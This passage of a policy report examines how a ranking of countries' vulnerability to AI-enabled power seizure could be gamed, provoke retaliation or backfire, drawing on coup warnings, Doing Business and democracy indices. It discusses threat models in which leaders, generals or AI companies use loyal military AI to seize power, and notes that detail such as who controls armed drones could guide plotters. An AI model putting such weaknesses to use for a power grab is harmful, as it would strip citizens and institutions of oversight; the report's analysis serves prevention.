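The danger hasn't changed, but the score has risen by 15 points when the producer ignores the gap. The law accounts for 8 of these points and the secrecy for 7. In general, if a country has *n* equally weighted indicators, hiding one of them changes its average by:

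(average of the others − hidden score) / n

Here that is (55 − 20) / 5, or 7 points. A government therefore gains by hiding any indicator that scores below the average of the rest, and it gains most by hiding the worst. A single gap would have much less effect in CORDA, which has 117 indicators, but a government could classify the data for several at once.

Counting missing data as zero removes the reward for secrecy. The country now loses 4 points by hiding the inventory, though it still ends up 4 points above where it started because of the law. A government with something embarrassing in its inventory might gladly accept so small a loss. The method also treats a poor country that never had the staff to compile an inventory the same as a rich one that kept its inventory secret.

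A geometric average, which CORDA's creators considered for other reasons, would make the empty law less rewarding and the secrecy more rewarding. If missing data were ignored, the country's score would rise from 38.1 to 43.7 after the law and to 53.2 after the secrecy. The law would earn 5.6 points rather than 8, because a geometric average gives less credit for a high score in one area when there is a low one elsewhere. For the same reason, hiding the low score would earn 9.5 points rather than 7. The producer couldn't solve this by counting the gap as zero, because a single zero makes the whole geometric average zero.

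### When a warning makes a leader more dangerous

The worst outcome described so far is that a government improves its score without reducing the danger. A government could also take the ranking's warning seriously and respond in a way that increases the danger.

Leaders have long tried to protect themselves from coups by promoting loyal officers and building up a presidential guard. A president whose country ranked as highly vulnerable to an AI-enabled power seizure might react similarly by putting military AI under the president's direct command, banning rival AI projects and replacing officers whose loyalty is in doubt with machines. Each step would make it harder for generals or an AI company to overthrow the government, but would also make it easier for the president to ignore an election.

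Suppose that over the next ten years there is an 8% chance of a takeover by generals or a company, and a 2% chance that the president seizes power unlawfully. Tighter control cuts the first risk to 2% but raises the second to 10%. The president is much safer, but the country's total risk rises from about 10% to about 12%. These figures are invented, and tighter control might sometimes reduce the total. But a response that makes sense for the president won't necessarily be good for anyone else.

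AI could make this form of self-protection more effective than ever. Presidential guards have commanders who can change sides, and even dictators need generals, spies and officials who could join forces to remove them. Stead and Hobbs warn that loyal AI could weaken or replace this ruling coalition. Forethought worries that a head of state could misuse military purchasing to build a personal guard, or replace officials who might refuse an order or report it.

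A leader could seize power without having planned to from the start. The LSE article distinguishes wanting to take power from having the opportunity, and Forethought suspects that some leaders would consider taking power only if they saw a clear opening. A president who took personal control of the army's AI purely out of fear would create that opening, both for themselves and for any later president who inherited the system.

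It is hard to know how often a ranking would cause this. Leaders who fear a coup rarely need a ranking to alert them, and their intelligence services know far more about local plots than any think tank does. A published rank would probably matter more as an excuse. A president could cite it in a debate over military AI and argue that outside experts had called for tighter control. The legislature would then have to explain why it wanted to share command of weapons that had just been described as vulnerable in a respected index. Opponents could use the same ranking to argue for courts and committees with real power over government AI, and they might win where those institutions are still strong.

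Putting every military AI system under one secure command could protect those systems from hackers, which would improve a country's indicators for cyber security or clear lines of authority. But it could also make the president harder to remove. If the ranking's producer combined all the indicators into a single score, the country could rise in the ranking as a result of this change, and the score might not show that the president had gained power.

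## The political and diplomatic cost of publishing that a state is vulnerable

Many governments would want the producer of a vulnerability ranking to withdraw it, though some might welcome the ranking as an excuse for tighter control. Officials can answer a low grade for courts or business rules by pointing to their record, but a vulnerability score is much harder to rebut because it concerns what someone might do to the state, not what the government has done.

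A warning can be sound even if nothing happens. Ward and Beger (2017), in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, estimated the chance of a coup attempt in 161 countries. The highest was 12%, for Burundi, and Turkey's was 10%. They listed the 30 countries most at risk but expected only about five attempts worldwide that year. Even if all five had happened in listed countries, at least 25 governments could have complained that the warning about them never came true.

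The producer of a ranking of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure couldn't test the method on past cases, as Ward and Beger could with coups. A government could fairly object that no number of years without a power seizure would prove such a ranking wrong.

A warning also casts suspicion on particular people. In March 2016, Turkey's armed forces threatened legal action against media that had speculated about a coup, complaining that such reports could "negatively affect the morale and motivation of our armed heroes" (DW, *Turkish military denies coup plans*, 2016). An AI ranking could cast suspicion on a much smaller group than an army's officers. Forethought thinks heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI companies are the most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. In a country with two such companies, a bad score for corporate oversight would be close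 to an accusation against two identifiable executives.

### Early warning at the United Nations and the African Union

Governments have resisted warnings even from organisations they belong to. In 2000, a panel led by the diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi recommended that the United Nations set up an office to analyse information about possible conflicts. The secretary-general asked for 16 new staff and planned to move 37 more from other departments, according to the Stimson Center's *The Brahimi Report and the Future of UN Peace Operations* (2003). The Security Council welcomed the idea, but a committee of member states that oversees peacekeeping wanted to delay it. The UN tried again in 2001 with half as many analysts. The committee still advised delay and asked that any existing analysts work only on current missions, which would have kept them from looking ahead. Member states eventually agreed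 to three posts.

Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, were especially suspicious. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, suggests that some feared the office would become a channel for other countries' intelligence. Others may have thought that an analysis of unrest in their country would make foreign intervention more likely, even if it used only public information. These motives are guesses, and several earlier UN units of this kind had also failed, at least one of them short of resources. But UN members already tolerated the UN's annual Human Development Report, which ranks countries on social and economic development, and still wouldn't pay for an office to assess which countries might fall into conflict.

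The African Union built a system to warn of coming crises, but its members denied the warnings. Its analysts looked for signs of instability in newspapers, academic papers and other open sources. The Institute for Security Studies' *Denialism plagues Africa's early warning system* (2017) reports that they often couldn't present their findings on a country without that country's approval. Some governments lobbied allies on the Peace and Security Council, which decides how to respond to crises, to keep themselves off its agenda. By 2017, Zimbabwe had never been on the agenda despite years of political instability. In March of that year, the council complained of "continued denials" of credible warnings. The union had also designed a fuller assessment of each country's structural weaknesses, but could carry it out only with the country's consent.

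The African Union later lost its early warning unit in a reorganisation. It is unclear whether this was a mistake or a failure to understand what the unit did (Engel 2022), so the loss isn't clear evidence of sabotage. Amani Africa's *Informal Consultation between the PSC and CPAPS on Early Warning* (2024) reports that the unit's work passed to regional desks and that governments were still citing sovereignty to resist warnings.

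In August 2026, the African Union Peace and Security Council approved the prototype of a system that will warn of failures in governance. The council's *Communiqué of the 1364th meeting of the PSC* (2026) calls for the system to be "internal" and says it must not act as "an external monitoring or punitive instrument". African governments evidently see some value in warnings about governance, as long as they control who issues and receives them.

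### A softer name and self-assessment

The Fund for Peace, an American organisation, first published its Failed States Index in 2005. It chose the word "failed" to get attention, although it didn't think every country on the list had failed. Hendry (2014), in *Fragile States Index 2014*, explains why the organisation changed the name. It was discussing terminology more than the problems it measured, and politicians in countries affected by conflict had learned to use the name to dismiss the whole index.

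The new word, "fragility", is also highly controversial in many countries, according to GSDRC's *The Fragility Spectrum*, which notes that many people prefer to talk about "resilience". The latest edition of the OECD's *States of Fragility* has dropped "fragile context" as a general label. Changing the name can remove an easy excuse for objecting, but governments may come to resent any word for a state that could break down. In an AI ranking, the most offensive words would probably be "power seizure", and a producer could hardly leave them out without hiding what the ranking was about.

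Some governments have agreed to assess their own fragility. The g7+, a group of countries affected by conflict, describes fragility as a spectrum that any country can move along and rejects the idea that it is merely a label for failed nations. According to g7+ (2021), South Sudan, Sierra Leone, Liberia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Timor-Leste and the Comoros had all carried out assessments. The method is qualitative and meant to identify the stage a country has reached, so it doesn't produce a score that journalists could turn into a league table.

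These governments had a reason to describe their own weaknesses, because they wanted donors to support them on terms that suited their circumstances. A rich country with advanced AI has no comparable reason. Self-assessment also works badly if the president is the main danger, since the president's staff would probably write the assessment.

### Coup warnings in Nigeria, South Korea and Turkey

In 2005, the US National Intelligence Council published a discussion paper on Africa's next 15 years, based on a conference of outside experts. One risk it mentioned was a coup by junior officers that might lead to Nigeria's collapse. A Bloomberg report, reposted by GhanaWeb as *Nigeria 'Collapse' May Drag Ghana Down* (2005), began by saying that Nigeria "faces" outright collapse. *Report on Nigeria misguided and totally misleading* (2005), by the Nigeria High Commission in Nairobi, blamed Western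 prejudice and "discredited intelligence agencies".

President Olusegun Obasanjo called the experts "prophets of doom", but he also sent the paper to the Senate. According to GhanaWeb, he explained that Nigerians could prevent what others projected for them if they knew about it. Onwudiwe, a Nigerian commentator, thought the warning also gave Obasanjo the argument for national unity he needed to get his critics in the House of Representatives "off his back".

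The paper was still causing trouble years later because many Nigerians had come to believe that the American government had predicted their country would break up in 2015. In *U.S. Government Never Predicted Nigeria Break Up in 2015*, Campbell recalls that he tried to correct this belief while he was the American ambassador, and that people accused him personally of making the prediction. The paper's first page said that it didn't represent official policy. That disclaimer had little effect, so a producer can't expect the public to remember the confidence intervals around a vulnerability score.

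The South Korean government rejected a warning of martial law that came true. In August 2024 Kim Min-seok, an opposition lawmaker, said that President Yoon Suk Yeol might declare it. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the presidential office called the allegations "groundless and politically motivated" and that a leading member of the ruling party called Kim a rumormonger. The defence minister complained that a similar controversy in 2017 had led to no indictments and only weakened counterintelligence. On 2 September the presidential office accused the opposition of trying to paralyse the government with baseless theories, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee, Irresponsible Provocation... Speak with Party Leader Position at Stake*.

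Yoon declared martial law on 3 December and sent troops and police into parliament. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down, and Yoon lost his office and went on trial for insurrection (DW, 2025). *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* says most people had treated Kim's warning as partisan banter. A neutral organisation might have been harder to dismiss, but it might also have missed the danger. The statistical model described by LSE, which relies on conditions such as the army's influence in government, failed to predict the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021. An index built on similar conditions would probably not have singled out South Korea.

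Two days after the declaration, Kim said he was "100 percent" certain that Yoon would try again (The Korea Times, *Lawmaker says he's '100 percent certain' of second martial law declaration*, 2024). No second declaration followed. Kim may have been wrong, or the alarm may have helped to stop Yoon; the outcome is consistent with either.

The Turkish army complained about coup rumours a week after Michael Rubin, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Newsweek* that it could overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. DW couldn't establish which reports the army meant. Part of the army did attempt a coup that July. Istanbul prosecutors later investigated 17 people, including American politicians and academics, for suspected links to the movement that the government blamed for the attempt, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Gülen probe launched into some US bureaucrats*. The Globe Post names Rubin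 among them. Another was Henri Barkey, an American professor. Lehigh University's *Q&A* recounts that the Turkish press reported a warrant for his arrest. None of these reports says that Rubin's article prompted the investigation, but anyone asked after that to assess the loyalty of Turkish officers would have had good reason to refuse.

After Turkey's failed coup in 2016, Ward and Beger ran their model on earlier data and ranked the country 11th for the risk of a failed coup that year and 26th for the risk of any attempt. The ranks came too late for anyone to use as a warning, and there is no sign that Turkey's government reacted to them or to the 10% forecast for 2017. A table of 161 probabilities may provoke less anger than an article about what one country's officers might do. If so, a producer could avoid some anger by publishing scores without stories about who might seize power, but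 readers would learn less about the danger.

### Whether a warning can cause the event

Officials can also object that a public warning might help bring about the coup it warns of, because it could influence officers who are deciding whether to join. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who has studied coups in Ghana, argues that officers mostly try to end up on the same side as one another, so each does what he expects the rest to do. This is why plotters used to seize radio and television stations. As Ward and Beger explain, they wanted to make it look as if the coup had already succeeded.

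Economists study similar problems, such as runs on a currency, with models called global games. Each player has some private information about how weak the target is and must guess what the others will do. Public information can have an outsized effect in these models because each player knows that the others have seen it too.

Suppose two commanders can overthrow a government only if both of them join. A commander who stays out gets 0. One who joins gains 1 if the coup succeeds and loses 4 if it fails. If *p* is the chance of success once a commander has joined, then:

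expected gain from joining = *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4

A commander will therefore join only if the chance of success is above 80%.

| Situation | Chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both think the government is weak, but each sees only a 60% chance that the other will join | 60% | −1 |
| A public warning convinces each that the other will join | 100% | 1 |
| The president also reads the warning and improves security, so a joint attempt would work only 70% of the time | 70% | −0.5 |

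In the second case, the warning makes a coup worthwhile but not certain, because each commander could still expect the other to stay out. In the third case, the same warning prevents the coup. The result depends on whether plotters or defenders respond faster, and on whether they learn anything new from the warning.

Plotters would probably learn very little from a yearly ranking. Commanders know their colleagues better than any think tank does, and a composite index doesn't show which of them would join a coup or when. They can learn both from a radio broadcast announcing that the army has taken the capital. The ranking could be more useful to a legislature or a court, which has less inside information.

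There is little direct evidence on whether publishing a vulnerability score encourages plotters. According to LSE, a country that has had a coup in the past five years has a predicted coup risk about 10 percentage points higher, partly because the earlier coup shows later plotters that a takeover can work. But a real coup is much stronger evidence of what soldiers will do than a researcher's score, and the weaknesses that allowed the first coup may still be there.

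A researcher could compare countries that barely made a published list of the most vulnerable with countries that barely missed it. If the list causes coups, the first group should have more of them. But coups are rare. With five countries in each group and a 5% yearly risk of a coup attempt in each country, each group would average one attempt every four years, so it would take decades to detect anything but a huge effect.

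Government credit ratings are the closest parallel. A downgrade can raise a government's borrowing costs and so make default more likely. Sanyal feared a similar effect from India's democracy ratings. The effect is hard to isolate, because agencies often downgrade countries after bad news that would have frightened lenders anyway. Even a large effect would be weak evidence that a vulnerability ranking would encourage a coup. Lenders can sell a bond in minutes, and some funds have to sell when a rating falls below a certain grade, whereas an officer who reads a ranking has no obligation to act on it and would risk prison by doing so.

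AI would weaken the coordination argument further. Someone with an army of loyal machines, or with secret control over another army's machines, would need few followers and so wouldn't have to worry much about what other people expected. Such a person would gain more from the details behind a score than from the rank. For example, if an indicator showed that nobody outside the president's office had to approve orders to armed drones, a plotter would learn whose account to hack. A president probably knows of such gaps already, but an AI company's chief executive or a foreign government may not. Publishing the details of a specific weakness is therefore a more serious risk than publishing the rank, and a ranking's producer would have to weigh that risk against how much the details would help people trying to fix the weakness.

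### If the United States or China ranked badly

Governments already dispute much milder AI rankings. The IMF has an index of how ready countries are to adopt AI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2026, its head, Kristalina Georgieva, described a top group of countries that "make AI happen", a second group that only looks on and a third that hasn't yet worked out what is going on (Storyboard18, 2026). India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was on the same panel, on 20 January (Digital India, *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI*, 2026). He rejected the suggestion that India belonged in the second group, replying that Stanford University ranked India third for AI penetration, preparedness and talent (ThePrint, *Ashwini Vaishnaw rejects IMF Managing Director's suggestion*, 2026).

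Georgieva soon called the exchange a "small hiccup". She said the panel's moderator had been speculating and that the IMF considered India "one of the major forces in developing AI", according to NDTV's *'It Was The Moderator'* (2026). A month later, according to the IMF's *A Global Vision for Indian AI* (2026), she told a summit in India that the country was "on the forefront of making things happen", a phrase close to her description of the top group. The episode shows how quickly the head of an organisation that works with governments may soften a classification in public, even when the complaint is only about being called second-best. It does not show that the IMF changed India's score.

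A ranking of vulnerability to power seizure would matter most for the United States and China. Forethought warns that the leaders of a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could take control of the rest of the world. In 2025 it identified that country as the United States, and possibly China in future. A producer that omitted these two countries to avoid trouble would miss the largest part of the danger.

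If the United States ranked badly, the White House would probably dismiss the ranking's producer as biased, as it did with V-Dem. AI companies might also object, because a poor score could imply that their executives were a threat. The companies could then stop sharing information the producer needed. China's government would have trouble accepting any ranking that treated the Communist Party's control of the army as a weakness. China already comes last in the CORDA pilot, but a well-known annual ranking would attract far more attention.

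Each government would also have reason to quote the other's result. During the American presidential transition of 2016–17, Russia claimed that a coup might occur in the United States, without relying on a ranking. Ward and Beger put the risk at about 2%, which placed the country 103rd of 161, and attributed even this figure partly to its relatively high infant mortality. A hostile broadcaster could report the 2% without the explanation.

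Opposition parties would also quote the ranking against their own governments, and one purpose of a ranking is to help them be heard. But if only one side quoted it, the other side's voters might see its producer as a political opponent. South Korea's government could easily dismiss the martial law warning because it came from a rival politician.

Publishers can worsen the diplomatic backlash against an index by including their own political views. *Democratic Backsliding Risk Index (DBRI) 2026* (Pina and Vasilescu, 2026) combines 18 indicators into a score for the risk of further democratic decline, and finds the lowest risks in Norway, Denmark and Taiwan. In the foreword, the president of the Spanish foundation that published the index calls China's government totalitarian and condemns its claim to Taiwan. Many readers will agree, but a Chinese official could quote the foreword to dismiss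 the index without discussing any of its indicators.

Retaliation would probably hurt local experts most. A government can ban or sanction a foreign producer, as Russia and China did with Freedom House, but its police can't easily reach the producer's staff abroad. They can reach a retired colonel living in the country who explained how the army's drones receive their orders, and prosecutors could treat this as leaking military secrets. Funders that do business in the country, such as an AI company or its investors, could lose contracts there. The producer's home country is safer because its government can say it doesn't control a private ranking, though this would be less convincing if it had paid for the ranking.

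An unfavourable ranking could also damage cooperation on AI safety, though there is no direct evidence that one has. Governments might share less about their tests of dangerous AI if they thought the information would end up in a public score. The experience of the UN and the African Union suggests that this risk is greatest when governments cooperate through the same organisation that issues the warning. By contrast, Georgieva attended India's AI summit as planned a month after the argument in Davos. A dispute over vulnerability would be more serious, but governments often keep working together while publicly criticising each other's reports. A private producer with no part in safety negotiations would put less at risk than an international body that both hosted the talks and published the ranking.

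### The case for publishing

The main argument for publishing is that a private warning may go to the person who is planning to seize power. Intelligence services normally report to the executive. If they concluded that a president could use the army's AI to ignore an election, a confidential report to the president wouldn't protect anyone. Legislators need to know about the danger to hold a hearing on it, and judges can rule on it only if someone knows enough to bring a case. Voters need to know that one person may be able to give orders to armed robots alone before they can ask a candidate whether several officers will have to approve those orders.

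Obasanjo chose to send the American paper to Nigeria's Senate. Another president might have kept a private paper to himself, but this one was already on the internet. The African Union's warnings often went no further than its own officials, because member states could keep a subject off the agenda. The two cases show that a government can suppress a private warning much more easily than a public one, but they don't prove that public warnings prevent coups.

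There is also a case for publishing early. Forethought argues that protections must be in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, because a leader who already has that help can remove the protections. It adds that even powerful people have good reason to support strong protections while they don't know who would benefit from a coup. An early warning could reach these people before any of them had an advantage to defend. Officials would also find it easier to accept a rule that applied to every future president than one that looked like an accusation against the current president.

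Publishing a ranking can do harm even when a country scores well. A government could quote a good rank to resist stronger oversight, and the public might relax. The 2% forecast for the United States and the model that missed the Capitol assault both relied on conditions associated with ordinary coups, and a ranking of AI risks could be wrong in ways that nobody has yet had a chance to discover. As LSE explains, a lower threshold for calling a country high-risk catches more real dangers but raises more false alarms. The governments most likely to complain will press for a higher threshold, which misses more real dangers, and citizens who would have wanted a warning won't know that they missed one.

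## Ways to protect a ranking and what each one gives up

The producer of a ranking can make it harder to alter, harder to game and safer for the people who contribute to it. Each protection means giving up something, usually money, speed or public attention, and some protections work against others. Open data, for example, helps outsiders catch a false score, but it also helps a government find the easiest way to raise its own score.

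### Pressure on the producer

After investigating Doing Business, Machen and colleagues recommended ways to stop World Bank managers from altering a ranking again. They wanted the team to write down its procedures, so that employees who received an improper order could point to the rule it broke. They also recommended that senior management approve changes in method, that the Bank tighten its controls on late changes to data, and that nobody outside the team see the ranks before the report was final. Someone outside the team would routinely audit the data, and outside researchers could get the underlying data after publication. No single manager would decide whether to renew an employee's short-term contract. They recommended safeguards on the Bank's paid advice to governments, but not a ban.

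Keeping China's rank from the president's aides would have helped in 2017, because they could hardly have asked how to improve a rank they didn't know. Approval by senior managers would have been useless, because the pressure came from them. Open data would probably not have exposed the changes, since anyone who repeated the calculation with the altered answers would also have put China 78th. To spot the changes, outsiders would have needed a record of each one, with the old value, the new value and the reason. An audit also has to cover the affected edition, which the Bank's audit in 2018 did not.

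These protections also have drawbacks. If nobody outside the team sees a draft, the Bank's own country specialists can't point out mistakes in it. Written rules can force a team to publish a figure that every member believes is wrong.

### What Business Ready adopted

Business Ready, the successor to Doing Business, covered 50 economies in its first edition in 2024. The second edition, the World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025), covers 101, and in it the Bank promises data on 164 by the end of 2026. In late November 2026, the World Bank's website still listed the 2025 edition as the latest.

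Business Ready scores each economy from 0 to 100 on three "pillars": the quality of its regulations, the public services that help firms comply with them, and how easily firms can comply in practice. It also scores economies on ten topics, such as taxation and insolvency. Almost 5,000 local experts and 58,000 firms supplied the data for 2025. The Bank publishes no overall score or rank, but it names the leader on each pillar (Czechia, South Korea and Singapore in 2025) and sorts economies into fifths.

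World Bank's *Business Ready (B-READY) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023) and World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025) describe safeguards that match many of the lawyers' recommendations:

| Recommendation | Business Ready |
|---|---|
| Write down procedures | The Bank publishes a manual and a methodology handbook |
| Control late changes to data | Staff can't change an expert's answer, only the expert can |
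| Keep ranks inside the team until the report is final | There is no official overall rank to leak, though scores could still leak |
| Audit the data routinely | The 2023 document on safeguards doesn't mention a routine audit |
| Share the underlying data | The Bank publishes detailed data and tools for repeating its calculations |
| Limit conflicts from paid advice | A sister team does paid studies, but the two teams can share staff |

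The rule on experts' answers, a direct response to what happened with China, makes errors harder to fix. Staff who see that an expert has misread a question must persuade the expert to correct the answer. The sister team, which compares cities within a country, lets its staff change an answer if they have evidence and a supervisor approves, but this relies on the supervisor being honest.

The sister team also still has the old conflict of interest. Governments usually request its studies, may pay for them, help choose the topics and cities, and can see each report two weeks before publication. The Bank had stopped Doing Business employees from giving governments paid advice on the subjects they measured, but it now lets managers move staff and money between the sister team and the global one, and invites the sister team to meetings that review the global data. This makes sense, because people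 who have studied ten cities in a country will notice mistakes that others miss. Managers must check for conflicts of interest, and staff may not take instructions from governments.

These safeguards have barely been tested. Of the four economies whose Doing Business data the Bank altered, only Azerbaijan is in the 2025 edition of B-READY. The World Bank's *Economies covered by B-READY* schedules China and Saudi Arabia for 2026 and the United Arab Emirates for 2027. No comparable scandal has emerged so far, but the changes to China's data stayed secret for almost three years. *B-Ready for more ill-founded private-sector solutions* (2023), by the campaign group Bretton Woods Project, complains that the Bank ignored demands for an independent evaluation when it designed the new report.

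### Gaming

Business Ready takes much of its third pillar from surveys of firms, whose answers a government can't change just by passing a law. The Bank has expanded these surveys from about 15 countries a year to about 60. Publishing the pillars separately also helps readers see when a country's laws are better than its services. On average, economies scored 66 for regulations and 54 for public services in 2025. Part of that gap may arise because the questions about services were harder, so the comparison between countries is more informative than the gap.

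Surveys are slow and expensive. The Bank surveys each economy every three years, and some answers in the edition published in December 2025 dated from December 2021. A reform or a deterioration could therefore take years to affect a country's score, and a four-year-old survey of how an army uses AI would be almost worthless.

Surveys are also imprecise. Business Ready's 2025 edition surveyed an average of about 574 firms per economy. If half the firms in a simple random sample of that size reported a problem, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, or nearly 6 for the difference between two such countries. The surveys also miss unregistered firms and those with fewer than five employees. In a repressive country, people may be afraid to answer honestly. Measuring services can also penalise poor countries, since scores on that pillar are the most closely linked to national income.

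Another protection is to measure different things each year. Suppose a producer could check 20 procedures but has money for only five, and a government improves five procedures by 40 points each. Across all 20, the average improvement is 10 points. If the producer always checks the same five, and those are the ones the government improved, the score rises by 40. If the producer instead draws five at random after the reforms, the expected rise is:

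40 × 5/20 = 10

The government no longer gains by concentrating on the measured procedures, but its score now depends heavily on luck. There is a 19% chance that the draw includes none of the improved procedures, so that a real reform does not raise the score, and a 7% chance that it includes at least three, which would raise the score by 24 points or more. Scores from different years also become harder to compare.

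Keeping the whole list secret would be worse. India's government copied the Doing Business indicators almost exactly into its reform plan, which it couldn't have done if they had been secret. Voters couldn't check a secret indicator, and a producer under pressure could choose the indicators after seeing which countries they favoured. Freedom House, V-Dem and the World Bank all publish their questions. A reasonable compromise is for the producer to publish all 20 procedures, draw five by lot, give an auditor a sealed list of those five before collecting any data, and reveal the list with the scores.

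Counting missing data as zero removes the reward for secrecy, but it also penalizes countries that never collected the data. The producer could instead publish a range, scoring the missing value as 0 for the low end and 100 for the high end. In the earlier example, the country that classified its AI inventory would get "44 to 64" instead of 55. A government that wanted a better-looking result would have to publish the inventory. The producer could also state whether the government refused to provide the data or never collected it. If many values were missing, though, the range would be too wide to be much use.

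Business Ready includes an economy only if the World Bank can collect data there from experts and firms. That rule is sensible for a study of business rules, but in a ranking of vulnerability to a power seizure it would let the most secretive governments avoid being rated.

### Disputes over small differences

Bands stop governments from arguing over whether they belong in 41st or 46th place. They also make the boundaries between bands more important. India, for example, lost its Free status when its score fell by four points. Business Ready sorts economies into fifths, so an economy can also drop into a lower band because others improved, which can't happen with fixed boundaries.

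A producer can reduce disputes at a boundary by moving a country only when its score has passed the boundary by a set margin. With a boundary at 70 and a margin of 2, a country in the upper band would stay there until it fell below 68, and would then need more than 72 to return. This delays warnings, because a country that fell from 71 to 69 one year and below 68 the next would be downgraded a year late.

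Uncertainty ranges deal with the problem more directly. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) provides them for almost all its indices, so that users can judge whether a difference is statistically significant. Suppose two countries score 61 and 60, each with a margin of 2 points, and the errors are independent. The margin for the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. That is larger than the 1-point gap, so the ranking should show the countries as tied. The weakness is that ministers and journalists tend to quote the score and leave out the range.

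V-Dem calculates its ranges from disagreement among its experts. Many of its questions ask an expert to choose a level from 0 to 4, and one expert's 2 may mean the same as another's 3. V-Dem's model assumes that each expert forms an impression of the country and then compares it with personal thresholds:

impression = true level + error

Suppose a country's true level is 0.5 on the model's scale, and experts' impressions of it vary around that level in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A strict expert who answers 3 or higher only if their impression is above 1 will do so about 31% of the time, while a lenient expert with a cutoff of 0 will do so about 69% of the time. A simple average would therefore lower the scores of countries that happened to have strict experts.

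V-Dem estimates the thresholds by having some experts rate more than one country and many experts rate the same short descriptions of imaginary countries. If one expert consistently rates the imaginary countries lower than colleagues do, the model treats that expert as strict and adjusts for it. The model also gives less weight to experts whose answers fit poorly with everyone else's, and it produces a wider range when there is little evidence or experts disagree.

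V-Dem's method handles honest differences in experts' standards well, but it can't correct for all the experts becoming gloomier together. It is also hard to explain. A minister can add up Freedom House's points by hand, but can't recalculate a V-Dem score without a computer and some training in statistics. The method also gives more weight to experts who tend to agree with the others, which could be a problem in a study of AI and power. If five experts know only the published rules and a sixth knows that the president's office can override them, the sixth will look unreliable.

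International IDEA avoids arguments about countries' overall order by not calculating one. It turns 155 indicators into 30 indices, grouped under representation, rights, rule of law and participation. It reasons that countries can organise democracy in different ways, which a single "mash-up" score would hide. A government with fair elections and weak courts gets a separate result for each, so nobody has to decide how much the elections should make up for the courts.

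The drawback is that almost every government can find something to boast about. This happens easily even in Business Ready, which has ten topics rather than 30 indices. In 2025, 57 of its 101 economies were in the top fifth on at least one topic, but only eight were in the top fifth on all three pillars.

### Retaliation

Anonymity is the most important protection for local experts. V-Dem withholds their names but publishes their individual scores under code numbers, so outsiders can still look for odd patterns. Readers have to trust that the experts are qualified, though, and a government can dismiss them because they are anonymous. An outside reviewer who checks the list of experts in confidence would partly answer that complaint.

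Anonymity is weaker in small countries and on specialised subjects. Business Ready may use as few as two experts per questionnaire in an economy with under a million people, and a minister there could probably guess who they were. The same would be true of experts on military AI almost anywhere. A producer could withhold separate answers from groups of fewer than, say, five experts, but outsiders would then be less able to check its work. The people who recruit experts are another weak point. The World Bank's sister team hires local firms to find contributors. It is not allowed to use firms affiliated with the government, but the police could still demand the names from an independent firm.

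Several funders protect a producer better than one, as Freedom House's losses in 2025 showed. If five funders pay equal shares, losing one removes 20% of the budget. This helps only if no single event would drive them all away, as one might if all five were American foundations or had invested in AI companies. Raising money from many sources also takes staff time, and each funder may want something different. Keeping offices and data in two countries would stop one government from shutting down the project, but would require a second set of lawyers and managers.

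A right of reply lets governments correct mistakes, but it can also become a channel for lobbying. Business Ready has a careful version. The Bank invites governments to fill in the same questionnaires as the private experts. Where the answers differ, staff ask the experts to look again, but the experts may keep their answers, so the government can't change its score directly. A vulnerability assessment could follow this model, with a fixed deadline and published replies. The producer should send each government the facts about its own country, without any ranks. If the method is public, the government can calculate its score from these facts, but not its rank, which also depends on other countries' data. Seeing the facts early would still give the government time to prepare an attack on the report or look for whoever supplied an embarrassing fact.

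Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as whose account controls a fleet of armed drones. A ranking's producer could brief officials on these privately. Because the head of government may be the one who would seize power, the producer would also have to brief people outside the executive, such as a parliamentary committee and the state auditor. Briefing more people makes a leak more likely.

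Governments have the least reason to retaliate against a self-assessment with outside review, because they help write the report. The assessment can also draw on knowledge that outsiders lack. However, detailed self-assessments are hard to compare across countries. International IDEA built its indices from an older framework for assessing single countries in detail, and it had to narrow that framework because some features couldn't be measured consistently everywhere. Outside reviewers can check the government's assessment only if they have access to the evidence and the right to publish their disagreements.

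### What happens when the ranks go

Simple public ranks create much of the pressure on governments, so a producer that removes them to prevent gaming may also remove the reason to reform. With Business Ready, the World Bank wanted to avoid "excessive hype" about rankings while still attracting public interest.

Journalists and officials ranked the countries anyway. *World Bank launches new business climate survey*, Lawder's Reuters report on the first edition, put Hungary, Estonia and Singapore in the "top spots". After the second edition, the head of the Philippines' anti-red-tape agency announced that the country had placed 53rd of 101, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report*. The Inquirer, another Philippine newspaper, reported that the country ranked 26th for regulations and last in its region for starting a business. The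 Bank had made this easy by publishing comparable scores, and it used the average of the three pillars in its own charts. A producer that publishes such scores should expect others to turn them into a league table, and may do better to publish one itself, with honest uncertainty ranges, than to leave it to officials who want good news.

It is too early to tell whether governments will reform for Business Ready as they did for Doing Business. But the State Department's trafficking tiers seem to have worked without exact ranks, mainly on governments below the line for acceptable effort. Most of the effect may therefore come from having a clear public line. A private organisation couldn't expect the same response, since it has no diplomats or aid budget to back up its grades.

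Reducing a ranking's pressure on governments isn't always a loss, either. In the earlier worked example, moderate pressure produced the most real reform, and stronger pressure mainly produced reform for show. Nobody knows what level of pressure would produce the most real reform in an actual government, but the example is a reason not to judge a design only by how strongly governments react to it.

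### Three forms for an AI vulnerability assessment

A producer could publish a yearly ranking of countries by their vulnerability to an AI-enabled power seizure. It could instead publish a profile of each country that answers the same set of questions, with no total score. Or it could send each country a confidential report.

| | Public ranking | Public profiles without ranks | Confidential reports |
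|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Strong incentive to find the cheapest points | Weaker incentive, though governments can pass empty laws and advertise their best results | Little public credit to gain, but officials can still mislead the reviewers |
| Retaliation | High risk, because every low rank is a headline | Moderate risk, mostly over particular findings | Lowest risk unless a report leaks |
| Usefulness | Gets attention, but a rank doesn't show what to fix | Shows legislators and voters which protections are missing, but gets less coverage | Can include dangerous details, but a leader can bury it or exploit it |

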